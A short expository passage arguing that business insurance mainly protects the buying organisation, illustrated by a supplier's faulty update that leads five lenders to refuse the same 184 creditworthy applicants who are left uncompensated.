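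Even generous insurance mainly protects the organisation that buys it. If a supplier's faulty update makes five lenders refuse the same 184 creditworthy applicants, the lenders may be able to claim for lost income. The applicants will usually get nothing unless they discover the mistake and can prove that a lender owes them compensation.
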